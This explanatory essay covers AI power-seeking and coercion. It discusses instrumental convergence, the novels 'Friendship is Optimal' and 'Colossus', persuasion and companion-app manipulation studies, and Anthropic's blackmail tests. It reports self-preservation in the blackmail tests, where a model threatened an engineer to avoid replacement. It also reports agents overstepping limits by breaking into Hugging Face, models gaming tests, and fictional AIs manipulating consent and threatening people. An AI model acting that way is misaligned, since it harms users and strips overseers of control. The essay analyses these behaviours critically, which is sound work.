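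Nick Bostrom named this idea "instrumental convergence" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. An agent may want to keep its goals because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent that expects someone else to finish its work may not care whether it survives.

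Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of this argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, one to each. Shutting down has the highest reward in 6 of them, so a robot that always chooses the highest reward stays on in the other 18, or 75% of the cases, even though it doesn't value being on for its own sake. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the robot would stay on in 99% of the cases.

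The paper defines power as the value an agent can expect to achieve from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three such rewards is worth 3/4, so the position with more choices has more power. Turner and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in a broad class of environments, where the options after one action include a matching copy of the options after another, plus some extra ones. In these environments, for most ways of distributing the rewards, an agent that cares enough about the future does best by keeping the larger set of options open.

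The proof does not directly cover trained models, for several reasons:

- It concerns optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward. Training finds behaviour that scores well enough, which may be far from the best possible.
- "Most" means most ways of distributing the rewards, including many that no developer would choose. Developers try to pick unusual ones, such as the 6 out of 24 in which shutting down is best.
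- The agent in the proof pursues its reward function. A model that developers have trained with rewards need not pursue reward at all.
- The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, whereas a real assistant sees only a small part of its own.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed the first of these gaps in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that an agent can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes easily enough. Their result still holds only for most settings, so it cannot predict what one carefully trained model will do.

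Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect that power would be useful to many AI systems, but a much weaker reason to expect that a particular system will seek it. How useful power is depends heavily on the task. A program that translates one page and then stops gains almost nothing from extra servers, while a program responsible for the success of a project, with no end date and no limit on the means, can nearly always use more.

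### *A Friendly Face*, step by step

In *A Friendly Face*, the assistant gains power by both routes. The table lists each power in story order and shows how the assistant got it.

| Step in the story | Handed over or taken |
|---|---|
| MegaAI, the company that makes Friendlyface, lets it write messages and book flights if the user confirms each action | Handed over |
| The safety team has four weeks to prove that Friendlyface is deceiving them and cannot, so the managers release it | Handed over |
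| Users connect their personal data and social media accounts, and companies buy licences for their employees | Handed over |
| MegaAI builds data centres and buys chip and robotics firms, with Friendlyface advising | Handed over |
| Rival companies suffer a hack, lose data and see their best staff leave for MegaAI | Probably taken, but nobody proves it |
| MegaAI's own employees adopt the assistant throughout the company | Handed over |
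| MegaAI fires the new head of the safety team after documents appear that make him look like a traitor | Probably taken, but the story leaves it open |
| The finance chief sends emails that Friendlyface has written, sometimes without knowing who the recipient is | Handed over |
| Friendlyface designs automated factories, and the few people who help to build them know little about their purpose | Handed over |
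| Officials worry about MegaAI's power but value the economic and military benefits, and regulation stalls | Handed over |
| The directors treat the assistant's suggestions as orders | Handed over |
| Friendlyface cuts people who resist off from their devices and bank accounts, and has some of them jailed or killed | Taken |

Only the last step is certainly a seizure, and Friendlyface can carry it out because people had already connected their phones and their money.

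MegaAI tries to prevent dependence by training Friendlyface to encourage users to spend less time with it and to see their friends, but they come to depend on it anyway. The three AI judges that rate its decisions do not prevent this either, because they rate decisions one at a time and do not consider who will be in charge after a billion acceptable ones. An assistant that writes a good email for the finance chief satisfies all three judges, even if it also writes every email for every company.

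At a retreat without electronic devices, the directors argue about whether any of this matters. The finance chief says they have become puppets. The technology chief replies that people always depend on their most useful technology, and that eight billion people could not live without electricity either. He is right about dependence, but an electricity grid has no aims that it could use this dependence to pursue. His comparison is reassuring only if Friendlyface has no aims beyond its service, which the safety team has been unable to establish.

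The story never reveals what Friendlyface wants. Near the end, people notice that it is building far more computing power than its services need, but they conclude only that its goal must require a lot of computing, which may be true of almost any goal. Instrumental convergence lets the writers make the behaviour believable without stating a motive. The story is limited in what it can add to the dispute over gradual disempowerment, because the critics of Kulveit and colleagues say that people would keep control if their AI systems were honest and obedient, and Friendlyface is probably neither.

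In the story, people resist with lawsuits, a magazine investigation and a few attacks on data centres, all of which fail. Jedlička's objection is fairly strong here, because a product that had visibly absorbed most of the economy within a year would probably meet larger and better organised opposition.

### Agents that exceeded their remit in 2026

Real AI agents have also done things that nobody authorised. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all of them in just 10 of the runs. The count alone doesn't show why the agents went beyond their instructions.

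A more serious case came in July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models and data. METR, the organisation that caught models cheating in its own tests, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

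According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this cautiously from what the agents wrote and did. If METR is right, the agents had a reason similar to ELOPe's, since something outside their remit looked useful for their task. They may have had no other interest in Hugging Face, just as ELOPe has no particular interest in weapons.

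Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, and in August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In the stories, people first give the machine lasting power. ELOPe survives its makers' attempt to shut it down, and Friendlyface can have its opponents fired. The July agents took access that nobody had given them, but they had no such lasting power. No company had come to depend on them, they controlled nobody's wages or bank account, and OpenAI could stop them without giving up anything it needed to operate.

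## Consent obtained by manipulation: Friendship is Optimal

The machine in *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, needs people's consent to upload them or alter their minds, unlike Friendlyface, which seizes its last powers without asking anyone. Her makers imposed this rule and she never breaks it, but she still uploads almost the whole human race.

The novella is fan fiction based on *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a cartoon about talking ponies. Iceman announced it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, as "a story about an optimizer", meaning a machine that pushes the world as far as it can towards one goal. It has fewer than 50,000 words, but many other authors later wrote stories in the same setting, and a fan press collected some of them in an anthology, according to *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021).

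### From an online game to other galaxies

Hanna runs a games studio called Hofvarpnir and is one of the world's leading AI experts. Loki, an AI she made for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, so the studio shut it down. She fears that somebody else's badly designed AI will destroy humanity, and she wants a safe one to exist first. When the toy company Hasbro offers the studio a contract for an online pony game, she builds her safe AI to run it. Its one goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Contributors to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, point out that Hanna was rich enough to build whatever AI she thought necessary and could have left out the ponies.

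The AI plays Princess Celestia, the ponies' ruler, and readers call her CelestAI. She controls every character in the game and improvises their lines, so each player meets ponies who suit him. She asks players what they think of the game and steers them with badges and points, which buy nothing but make people want a higher number. When David, a lonely young man, defends a shy pony, Butterscotch, from a bully pony, his character's kindness score rises by two. He and Butterscotch soon begin a romance.

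CelestAI then invents uploading, which destroys the human body and gives the mind a pony's body in the game. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill and have little to lose. She negotiates a deal with Hasbro to offer uploading commercially at Equestria Experience centres. Lars, a colleague of Hanna's, dislikes the deal but goes along with it because it will make him rich and let him claim the idea as his own. CelestAI wins David over by talking about his failures with women. A young girl named Rachel, whose mother abuses her, runs away to a centre and becomes a pony called Almond Tart.

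The world gets worse as people upload, because those with necessary but unsatisfying jobs have good reason to leave and nobody replaces them. Lars has made a fortune from uploading, but there is less and less to spend it on. Meanwhile, CelestAI stops anyone from building a rival. She deletes every copy of Hanna's research she can find online and persuades programmers who could repeat the work to upload. Stopping rivals also protects people, since she destroys another AI that was about to release a plague to force everyone's face into a smile.

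The last man on Earth refuses to upload until he dies. Soon afterwards CelestAI begins to turn the planet into computing material to run the game, and later does the same to the rest of the solar system, the Milky Way and other galaxies. She treats anything outside her programmed definition of a human as raw material. In one distant galaxy she persuades a six-limbed species that meets the definition to upload too, but she destroys other intelligent species that don't meet it. Iceman meant this as horror, though according to TV Tropes some readers took it for a wish come true.

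### How Lars comes to say yes

Hanna avoided Sledge's mistake of asking only for safety. CelestAI takes account of whatever a person cares about, so she would let Underhill have his tools back, provided he used them as a pony. Hanna also required CelestAI to get a person's spoken or written consent before uploading them or altering their mind, and prohibited her from lying to the studio's employees or coercing anyone into uploading.

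These restrictions do protect people. Williamson's humanoids didn't ask the man who attacked Sledge before operating on him, but CelestAI cannot do that to anyone without their consent. She could easily overpower the last man on Earth, but she lets him die as a human because he never consents to being uploaded.

Lars, who works at the studio, is a harder test of the consent rule because he thinks the ponies are too girly and does not want to become one. CelestAI makes him come to an Equestria Experience centre to talk to her. He complains that she coerces people by arranging events so that they end up having to upload. She replies that this is not coercion as her programming defines it. At a centre he drinks one of her virtual beers and is immediately drunk, and TV Tropes suggests that she has put a large dose of alcohol into his bloodstream. He eventually agrees to upload.

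The rule has several gaps, and CelestAI uses them all. It requires the speaker to say certain words, but not to understand them or be sober. It also doesn't restrict what she may do to his life before she asks. Her duty to tell him the truth hardly limits her, because she can choose which truths to tell. She rarely lies to anyone else either, since people who caught her lying would stop trusting her.

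Lars has a miserable first month as a pony. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and he admits he would have refused if she had offered this on the first day. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. She stares at him until he realises that she has. The bad month was her way of getting his consent to the alteration, and he gives it.

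### Why the rule fails

A surgeon asks for consent to find out what the patient wants, which works only if the surgeon has limited influence on the answer. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people really want to upload. If a neutral clerk asks them, perhaps 90 of those 100 say yes, along with 18 of the other 900 who are confused or in a bad mood. Of the 108 who agree, 83% want to upload, so a yes is good evidence of what someone wants. If CelestAI asks instead, all of the 100 say yes, and so do 855 of the 900. Only about 10% of those who agree want to upload, roughly the same proportion as in the whole group. Both the clerk and CelestAI followed the rule requiring consent, but a yes to CelestAI is almost no evidence that the person wants to upload.

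The consent rule gives CelestAI a reason to manipulate people. She wants to upload them but can upload only those who say yes, so she applies all the ingenuity she might have used on force to getting them to agree. Like the models that METR caught cheating, she meets the written requirement, getting a yes without the wish it is supposed to express. In general, a rule that requires consent fails when the system it restrains can influence whatever produces that consent.

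### Asking until the answer is yes

The simplest way to influence the answer is to ask again. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of agreeing to upload each day CelestAI asks, regardless of earlier answers. If CelestAI asks every day for a year, the chance that the person always refuses is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%, so the chance that they agree within the year is about 97%. The chance that they have agreed passes 50% on day 69.

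| Chance of a yes each time | How often she asks | Chance of at least one yes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Once a month | 11% |
| 1% | Once a week | 41% |
| 1% | Every day | 97% |
| 0.1% | Every day | 31% |
| 20%, on the person's worst day of the month | Once a month | 93% |

CelestAI can keep asking people who refuse to upload, and she needs them to agree only once because uploading is permanent. If people could come back, agreeing in a moment of weakness would lead to only a few unpleasant days. The last row of the table shows that a system that knows its user well doesn't have to pester them. It can ask just twelve times a year, waiting for moments such as a bereavement or the loss of a job.

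The calculation assumes that each day's answer is independent of the others, but a real person's answers are more consistent from day to day. If 1 person in 100 is willing and the other 99 will never agree, 1% of people would still say yes on the first day, but asking for a year would add nobody. If half of all people never agree and the other half have a 2% chance each day, the average on the first day is again 1%, but after a year about half have agreed. Some people also become more stubborn when pestered. But the world around them in the story keeps getting worse, so the daily chance is likely to rise.

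*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system, unlike a human persuader, doesn't get tired or have someone else to see, and can contact a person as often as works best. Defoloce's story *Always Say No* is set in the world of Iceman's novella, after most people have uploaded and civilisation has all but collapsed, according to its summary on TV Tropes. As the title indicates, anyone who wants to remain human has to refuse every time.

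### Rules that would make a yes count

Doctors and courts usually consider consent valid only if the person has the relevant information, is competent to decide, and decides voluntarily, without undue pressure. Hanna's rule does not fully require any of these. It comes closest to requiring a voluntary decision, because it bans coercion, but it defines coercion too narrowly.

| Condition | How CelestAI gets round it | A rule that would help |
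|---|---|---|
| Information | She tells people selected truths, and Lars learns only afterwards that she can change what he enjoys | An independent adviser explains the procedure, and the person must explain it back correctly |
| Competence | Lars is drunk and Rachel is a child | An independent examiner accepts only sober adults who are not in a crisis, and they must say yes again after a waiting period |
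| Voluntariness | She can ask as often as she likes and make ordinary life harder to bear | Only the person may raise the subject, and CelestAI must not make the alternatives worse |

A waiting period is a strong protection against repeated asking. If CelestAI needed a yes on three days in a row, a person with an independent 1% chance of agreeing each day would have about a 0.04% chance of satisfying the rule within a year, while a person with a settled wish to upload would satisfy it in three days. The rule also needs a check on competence, because CelestAI could keep Lars drunk for three days. Limiting how often she may ask is less effective. If she needed only one yes and asked once a year for 50 years, the first person would have a 39% chance of agreeing at least once. The table therefore leaves it to the person to raise the subject.

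Independent advisers and examiners would have to stay independent, but CelestAI can talk to them too. She could befriend an examiner or find him a better job and, if that failed, persuade him to upload. The safeguard would then depend on the judgement of a few people who are open to the same methods she uses on Lars.

Strict rules would also harm some of the people they protect. A dying patient might die before a waiting period ends. Under an age limit, Rachel would have to go back to her mother unless somebody else took her in. An exception for emergencies would help them both, but it would also reward CelestAI for every emergency she allowed to develop.

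Voluntariness is the hardest condition to secure, because one person's consent changes the choice that everyone else faces. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, one person wants to upload today. A second would rather stay but will go once one neighbour has left, a third will go once two have left, and so on up to the last, who will go only after the other 99. All 100 upload, although 99 preferred the town as it was. Each may be sober, well informed and unthreatened. CelestAI would need to persuade only the first, who might have gone without her help.

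No rule about individual consent can prevent this. To prevent it, CelestAI would have to keep the hospitals, shops and power stations running for the people who stayed, so that each of them could still choose between uploading and a decent life. Her goal gives her the opposite incentive, because a comfortable town is harder to empty. Rules about consent also don't help the species she doesn't count as human, because she never asks for their consent.

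### AI against expert human persuaders

No existing AI system resembles CelestAI, as Iceman later stressed in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023). But a system can be persuasive without a goal like hers, and researchers have measured how persuasive current models are.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. To measure how much ratings would change without persuasion, the researchers had other participants chat with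 an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best debaters, canvassers and selected members of the public won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics. The table gives the change each group produced, in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
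|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

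The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The best of them, a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average.

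The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the models wrote almost 300 words within a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the models' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds. This is a correlation between group averages, and the researchers could not tell why claims have this effect. People may add up the arguments, find one that suits them, or feel that such a long list must be right.

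False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. The finding also shows a weakness in Hanna's honesty rule: if sheer quantity persuades people, a system that never lies can still overwhelm someone with accurate statements that all support the same conclusion. An adviser who explains the procedure slowly and also presents the other side would help Lars more than a guarantee that each of CelestAI's sentences is true.

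In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A test with a new £1 bonus also showed no lasting effect on donations.

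The fading of these effects is reassuring for most decisions, because people can reconsider, but it would not help someone who had uploaded on the afternoon of the conversation. It does support a waiting period, as long as the system cannot talk to the person during it. It is unclear how long the period should be, since nobody measured opinions after a day or a week.

Giving up 21 pence or warming to a policy is a much smaller decision than giving up one's body. Many people who are easy to sway on a minor question might be impossible to persuade on one that could end their lives. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake, and that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect. The models also had none of CelestAI's other advantages. They had one short conversation with a stranger, could not choose when it took place, and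 could not affect that person's job, friends or bank balance. The experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people a system like CelestAI could talk into an irreversible choice.

### Apps that answer a goodbye with another request

Participants in those experiments could see that someone was trying to persuade them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied a less open kind of influence. Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner to talk to, and most of them earn more when users stay longer. The researchers examined what happens when a user says goodbye.

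The audit tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two people classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some companions suggested that the user was leaving too early, while others pleaded loneliness or hinted at a secret. A few ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to improve users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can do without them. The audit does not show whether the other companies designed these tactics or the models learned them in training. Because the users were simulated, it also doesn't show how people respond.

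De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and mostly wrote nothing more. When Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent between three and four messages. When she told them that she existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. In another version, Jessie pretended to grab the user's arm and said, "No, you're not going," and people stayed for 63 seconds. The researchers call that last tactic coercive, but Jessie had nothing to threaten anyone with, and the button worked as usual.

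People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, or because the needier or more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many users were polite, and some offered to come back later. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long friendship.

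When a user says goodbye, Jessie tries something else, much as CelestAI does when someone says no. The stakes are far lower for Jessie's users, who lost about a minute and could leave whenever they chose. But each extra message is another opportunity to ask, and the repeated-asking calculation shows how quickly small chances add up.

In a last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the goodbyes and its reply and imagined they were using the app. Those who read that the companion had grabbed the user's arm rated their likelihood of leaving the app at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 46 for those who read a neutral reply and 43 for those who read the promise of one more thing. People found the promise more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to leave the app, complain about it to others or think the company deserved a lawsuit. A company that removed manipulative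 replies only after complaints would probably keep the promise of one more thing, which worked best.

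## From persuasion to threats: Colossus and the blackmail experiments

Jessie could plead with a user who wanted to leave, but she could not make him worse off for leaving. An AI system that runs part of a person's life has that power. For example, a care robot might have the task of keeping an old woman well at home when she is thinking of moving in with her daughter. It might persuade her by truthfully pointing out that her daughter's house has steep stairs. It might manipulate her by nagging, by exaggerating how busy her daughter is, or by making her doubt her memory so that she leaves the decision to the robot. Or it might threaten to stop ordering her heart pills if she starts packing.

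The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which changes a person's options, from manipulation, which distorts how she chooses among them, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The robot's exaggerations leave the woman both options but mislead her about one. Its threat removes the option of moving and still receiving her pills.

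Some tactics are hard to classify as either persuasion or coercion. One group of theories treats manipulation as pressure that is too weak to count as coercion. In an example from medical ethics, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. A robot that sulked whenever the woman mentioned her daughter would be applying similar pressure. A ban on coercion alone, like CelestAI's, permits all such pressure short of whatever the ban defines as coercion.

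The robot could also lock the front door. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls this physical coercion, which acts on a person's body and doesn't require her to do anything. Volitional coercion usually works through threats, and the victim has to do something herself, such as unpack the suitcase.

### When stopping a service is a threat

Most modern work on coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, the robot coerces the woman into not moving if all of these hold:

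- It aims to keep her from moving.
- It tells her that it will do something that makes moving less attractive to her than staying.
- She finds this credible.
- She stays, and part of her reason is to make the robot less likely to do it.

The robot can coerce her by threatening to stop the pills even if it can't actually stop them. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick, notes that a successful bluff is also coercion. If she ignores the threat and moves, most philosophers would call it only attempted coercion.

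An offer has the same form as a threat. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "Your money or your life." Nozick distinguished the two by comparing what happens if the person refuses with a baseline, the course of events she could otherwise expect. Refusing a threat would leave her worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer would not.

For someone who already depends on a service, the baseline includes that service. If the robot has never handled medicine and proposes to start on the condition that the woman stays, it is making an offer. If it has ordered her pills for five years and nobody else knows the prescription, the same condition is a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a similar case from Nozick, in which a drug dealer threatens to stop selling to an addicted regular customer unless the customer assaults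 somebody. A stranger who proposed drugs in return for the same assault would be making an offer.

According to the handout, the dealer may not be threatening anyone, since he may only be changing his terms. A second handout from the course, also called *Coercion* (2026), attributes the same kind of problem to Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. In one version of Frankfurt's account, the victim must depend on the coercer to meet a need, and the coercer must exploit that dependence. Customers of one baker among many don't depend on him in that way.

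The demand also matters. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "fulfil your duties or I will fire you" with one who demands sex under the same threat. Likewise, a company that suspends an assistant because the customer hasn't paid is demanding what he owes. If it suspended the assistant until he voted for a particular candidate, it would be using his dependence to get something he never agreed to give.

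"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick showed the difference with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

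A machine with enough power could exploit the first meaning. It could let the woman's pills run out, wait until going without them was normal, and then offer to restore them if she met its conditions. This would not count as a threat under a rule that defined threats by what usually happens. It would count as coercion for the philosopher David Zimmerman, who held that an offer can coerce when the person making it is actively keeping the other party from something better.

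Dependence can also stop people from acting when nobody has threatened them, as it stops the technicians in Leinster's story. If a service AI truthfully told a hospital that its surgery schedule would collapse without the AI, that would be a warning. On Nozick's view, the same words could be a threat if the AI would cause the collapse partly to make switching it off less attractive.

### Colossus

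At the start of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the President of the United States of North America gives a computer in the Rocky Mountains sole and irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, and with it the means to threaten everyone. He expects this to make the world safer because the computer has no emotions and nobody can tamper with it. The computer's chief designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts. Joseph Sargent filmed the story in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.

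Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Forbin thinks the request fits the machine's defensive task, and both governments agree. The computers start with simple mathematics and quickly move on to theories that no human can follow. The two leaders, afraid for their military secrets, cut the link.

Both machines demand that the link be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the leaders comply. The leaders give in. In the novel the computers then destroy the missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands. In the film Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town, and both governments invent cover stories for the press.

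Colossus has no hands, so it uses threats to make people act for it. In the film, the machines order Soviet agents to kill Guardian's creator and threaten to hit Moscow if they don't. Cameras and microphones follow Forbin everywhere. He pretends to be having an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, hoping for privacy in bed so she can pass on messages.

The resistance tries to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices. In the novel, it detonates a sabotaged warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. It also orders Forbin to build a larger computer on the Isle of Wight and evicts the island's inhabitants. In the film's final broadcast, Colossus offers humanity a choice between peace with plenty and the peace of the dead, and tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel ends with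 the word "Never?"

Colossus's builders wanted to prevent war to protect their country and its freedom. Colossus tries to end war and treats freedom as expendable. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, it accepts deaths along the way, and unlike Asimov's Machines, it tells everyone what it is doing. Scott and Yampolskiy group Colossus with the humanoids and VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), as machines with the same goal.

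VIKI belongs to a company that sells household robots. It reasons that people endanger themselves through war and pollution, so protecting humanity requires taking away some of their freedom and sacrificing some lives. On VIKI's orders, the robots that customers have already brought home confine people to their houses. Colossus could do this only by threatening to bomb them.

### Why a small chance is enough

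A threat can work even if the victim thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose a government would lose 10 points by giving in to a machine, and the machine threatens a loss of 1,000 points if it refuses. If the government believes there is a 2% chance that the machine will carry out the threat, its expected loss from refusing is 2% of 1,000, or 20 points, which is more than it would lose by giving in. The break-even probability is 1%, the loss from giving in divided by the threatened loss.

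The arithmetic explains why Colossus punishes refusal. Before the first launch, the leaders might put the chance of an attack at 0.5%, which makes the expected loss from refusing 5, so they refuse. After one missile has flown, they might put the chance at 50%, which raises the expected loss to 500. A single punishment makes all the later threats more believable. The President had also removed a common reason to doubt a nuclear threat, which is that a human leader may lose his nerve. He wanted the enemy to be certain that Colossus would fire, and now he has the same reason to believe its threats against him.

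The victim must also believe that giving in will reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. If the chance of attack is 2% after a refusal and still 1.5% after compliance, complying means a loss of 10 plus an expected loss of 15, which is more than the expected loss of 20 from refusing. A machine that attacked people whether or not they obeyed would therefore be bad at coercion. The computers in the novel shoot down the missiles once the link is restored, which gives the leaders a reason to obey next time.

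The calculation also changes if people expect more demands. At a 2% risk, refusing once means an expected loss of 20, while meeting ten demands means a loss of 100. Refusing at the start leads to a smaller loss if it stops the threats, but not if the machine repeats the threat after every refusal.

If people followed this calculation literally, anyone could extract 10 points from them by threatening a large enough disaster. If the threatened loss is a million points, the threat needs only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being carried out. Governments sometimes refuse all demands of a certain kind so that nobody profits by making them. This policy deters a blackmailer who believes the government will stick to it, but it is much less useful against a machine that can test it by destroying a city and lose little by doing so.

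People facing a human tyrant have another protection, because he can't punish everybody. A ruler who makes the same demand of 1,000 people might have only enough police to punish five of those who refuse.

| People who refuse | Chance that each is punished | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 500 |
| 100 | 5% | 50 |
| 500 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

Since each person loses 10 by complying, refusing is better for everyone once more than 500 people do it. Until then, each person does better to obey, so the outcome depends on whether people can organise. Surveillance helps a ruler stop them from organising, which is one reason Forbin needs to fake an affair. But a machine that has missiles or controls every bank account can punish all 1,000 people at once, so refusing together doesn't protect them.

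### What the machine has to control

A machine's threats work only if it can do the harm, withhold it, and find out whether people have obeyed. It must also keep these powers for long enough, since a threat to act next week is empty if its owners can switch it off tonight. Colossus has the missiles, the cameras and a fortress with its own reactor, while Friendlyface has the phones and the bank accounts.

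If every launch needed two officers to turn keys, Colossus could request a launch but not carry one out. The President would lose some of the speed and certainty he bought the machine for. People who rely on an AI for an ordinary service can similarly protect themselves by keeping another way to get it. If a pharmacist also has the old woman's prescription and will deliver, she might lose only 50 points instead of 1,000 if the robot stopped helping her. At a 2% risk, her expected loss from refusing is then 1 point, and the threat works only if she thinks the robot is more than 20% likely to carry it out. A bank could let staff unfreeze an account without the AI's approval, but they would have to practise often enough to remember how.

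A second AI supplier protects customers only if the two systems don't cooperate. In *Colossus*, each superpower has its own machine to guard against the other side, and the machines combine within days of making contact. Private communication also helps, because people who can talk unobserved can plan a joint refusal or repair a safeguard.

These arrangements are far easier to make before the first threat. In the film, Forbin's colleagues need three years to replace the missile triggers with fakes, and they must do it while Colossus watches them. The plan is sound in principle, since the missiles could no longer do the threatened damage, but Colossus discovers it.

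### The blackmail experiments

A machine that knows a secret can coerce people with much less than a missile. Anthropic's 2025 report on testing Claude 4 described giving Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the finding that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

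Anthropic followed this in June 2025 with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models. According to Willison, the company stressed that the problem was not unique to its models. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, in which leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or stay in operation.

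The blackmail fits Nozick's account. The engineer could normally expect his emails to stay private, and the model proposed to make him worse off than that unless he dropped the plan to replace it. Revealing an affair may not be wrong in itself, but some philosophers, as Kiener explains, consider blackmail illegitimate because it ties an otherwise permissible act to an unrelated demand. The model's power came from its ordinary role as an office assistant that could read email. Blackmail does not require a real secret, since Scott and Yampolskiy warned in 2019 that faked videos could be used to automate it on a large scale.

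But the engineer was fictional, so the tests could only measure whether the model attempted blackmail. A real engineer could have confessed to his wife or told his manager, who could have cut off the model's access. The model's only leverage was a secret about one man, and it had no fortress like Colossus's to protect it.

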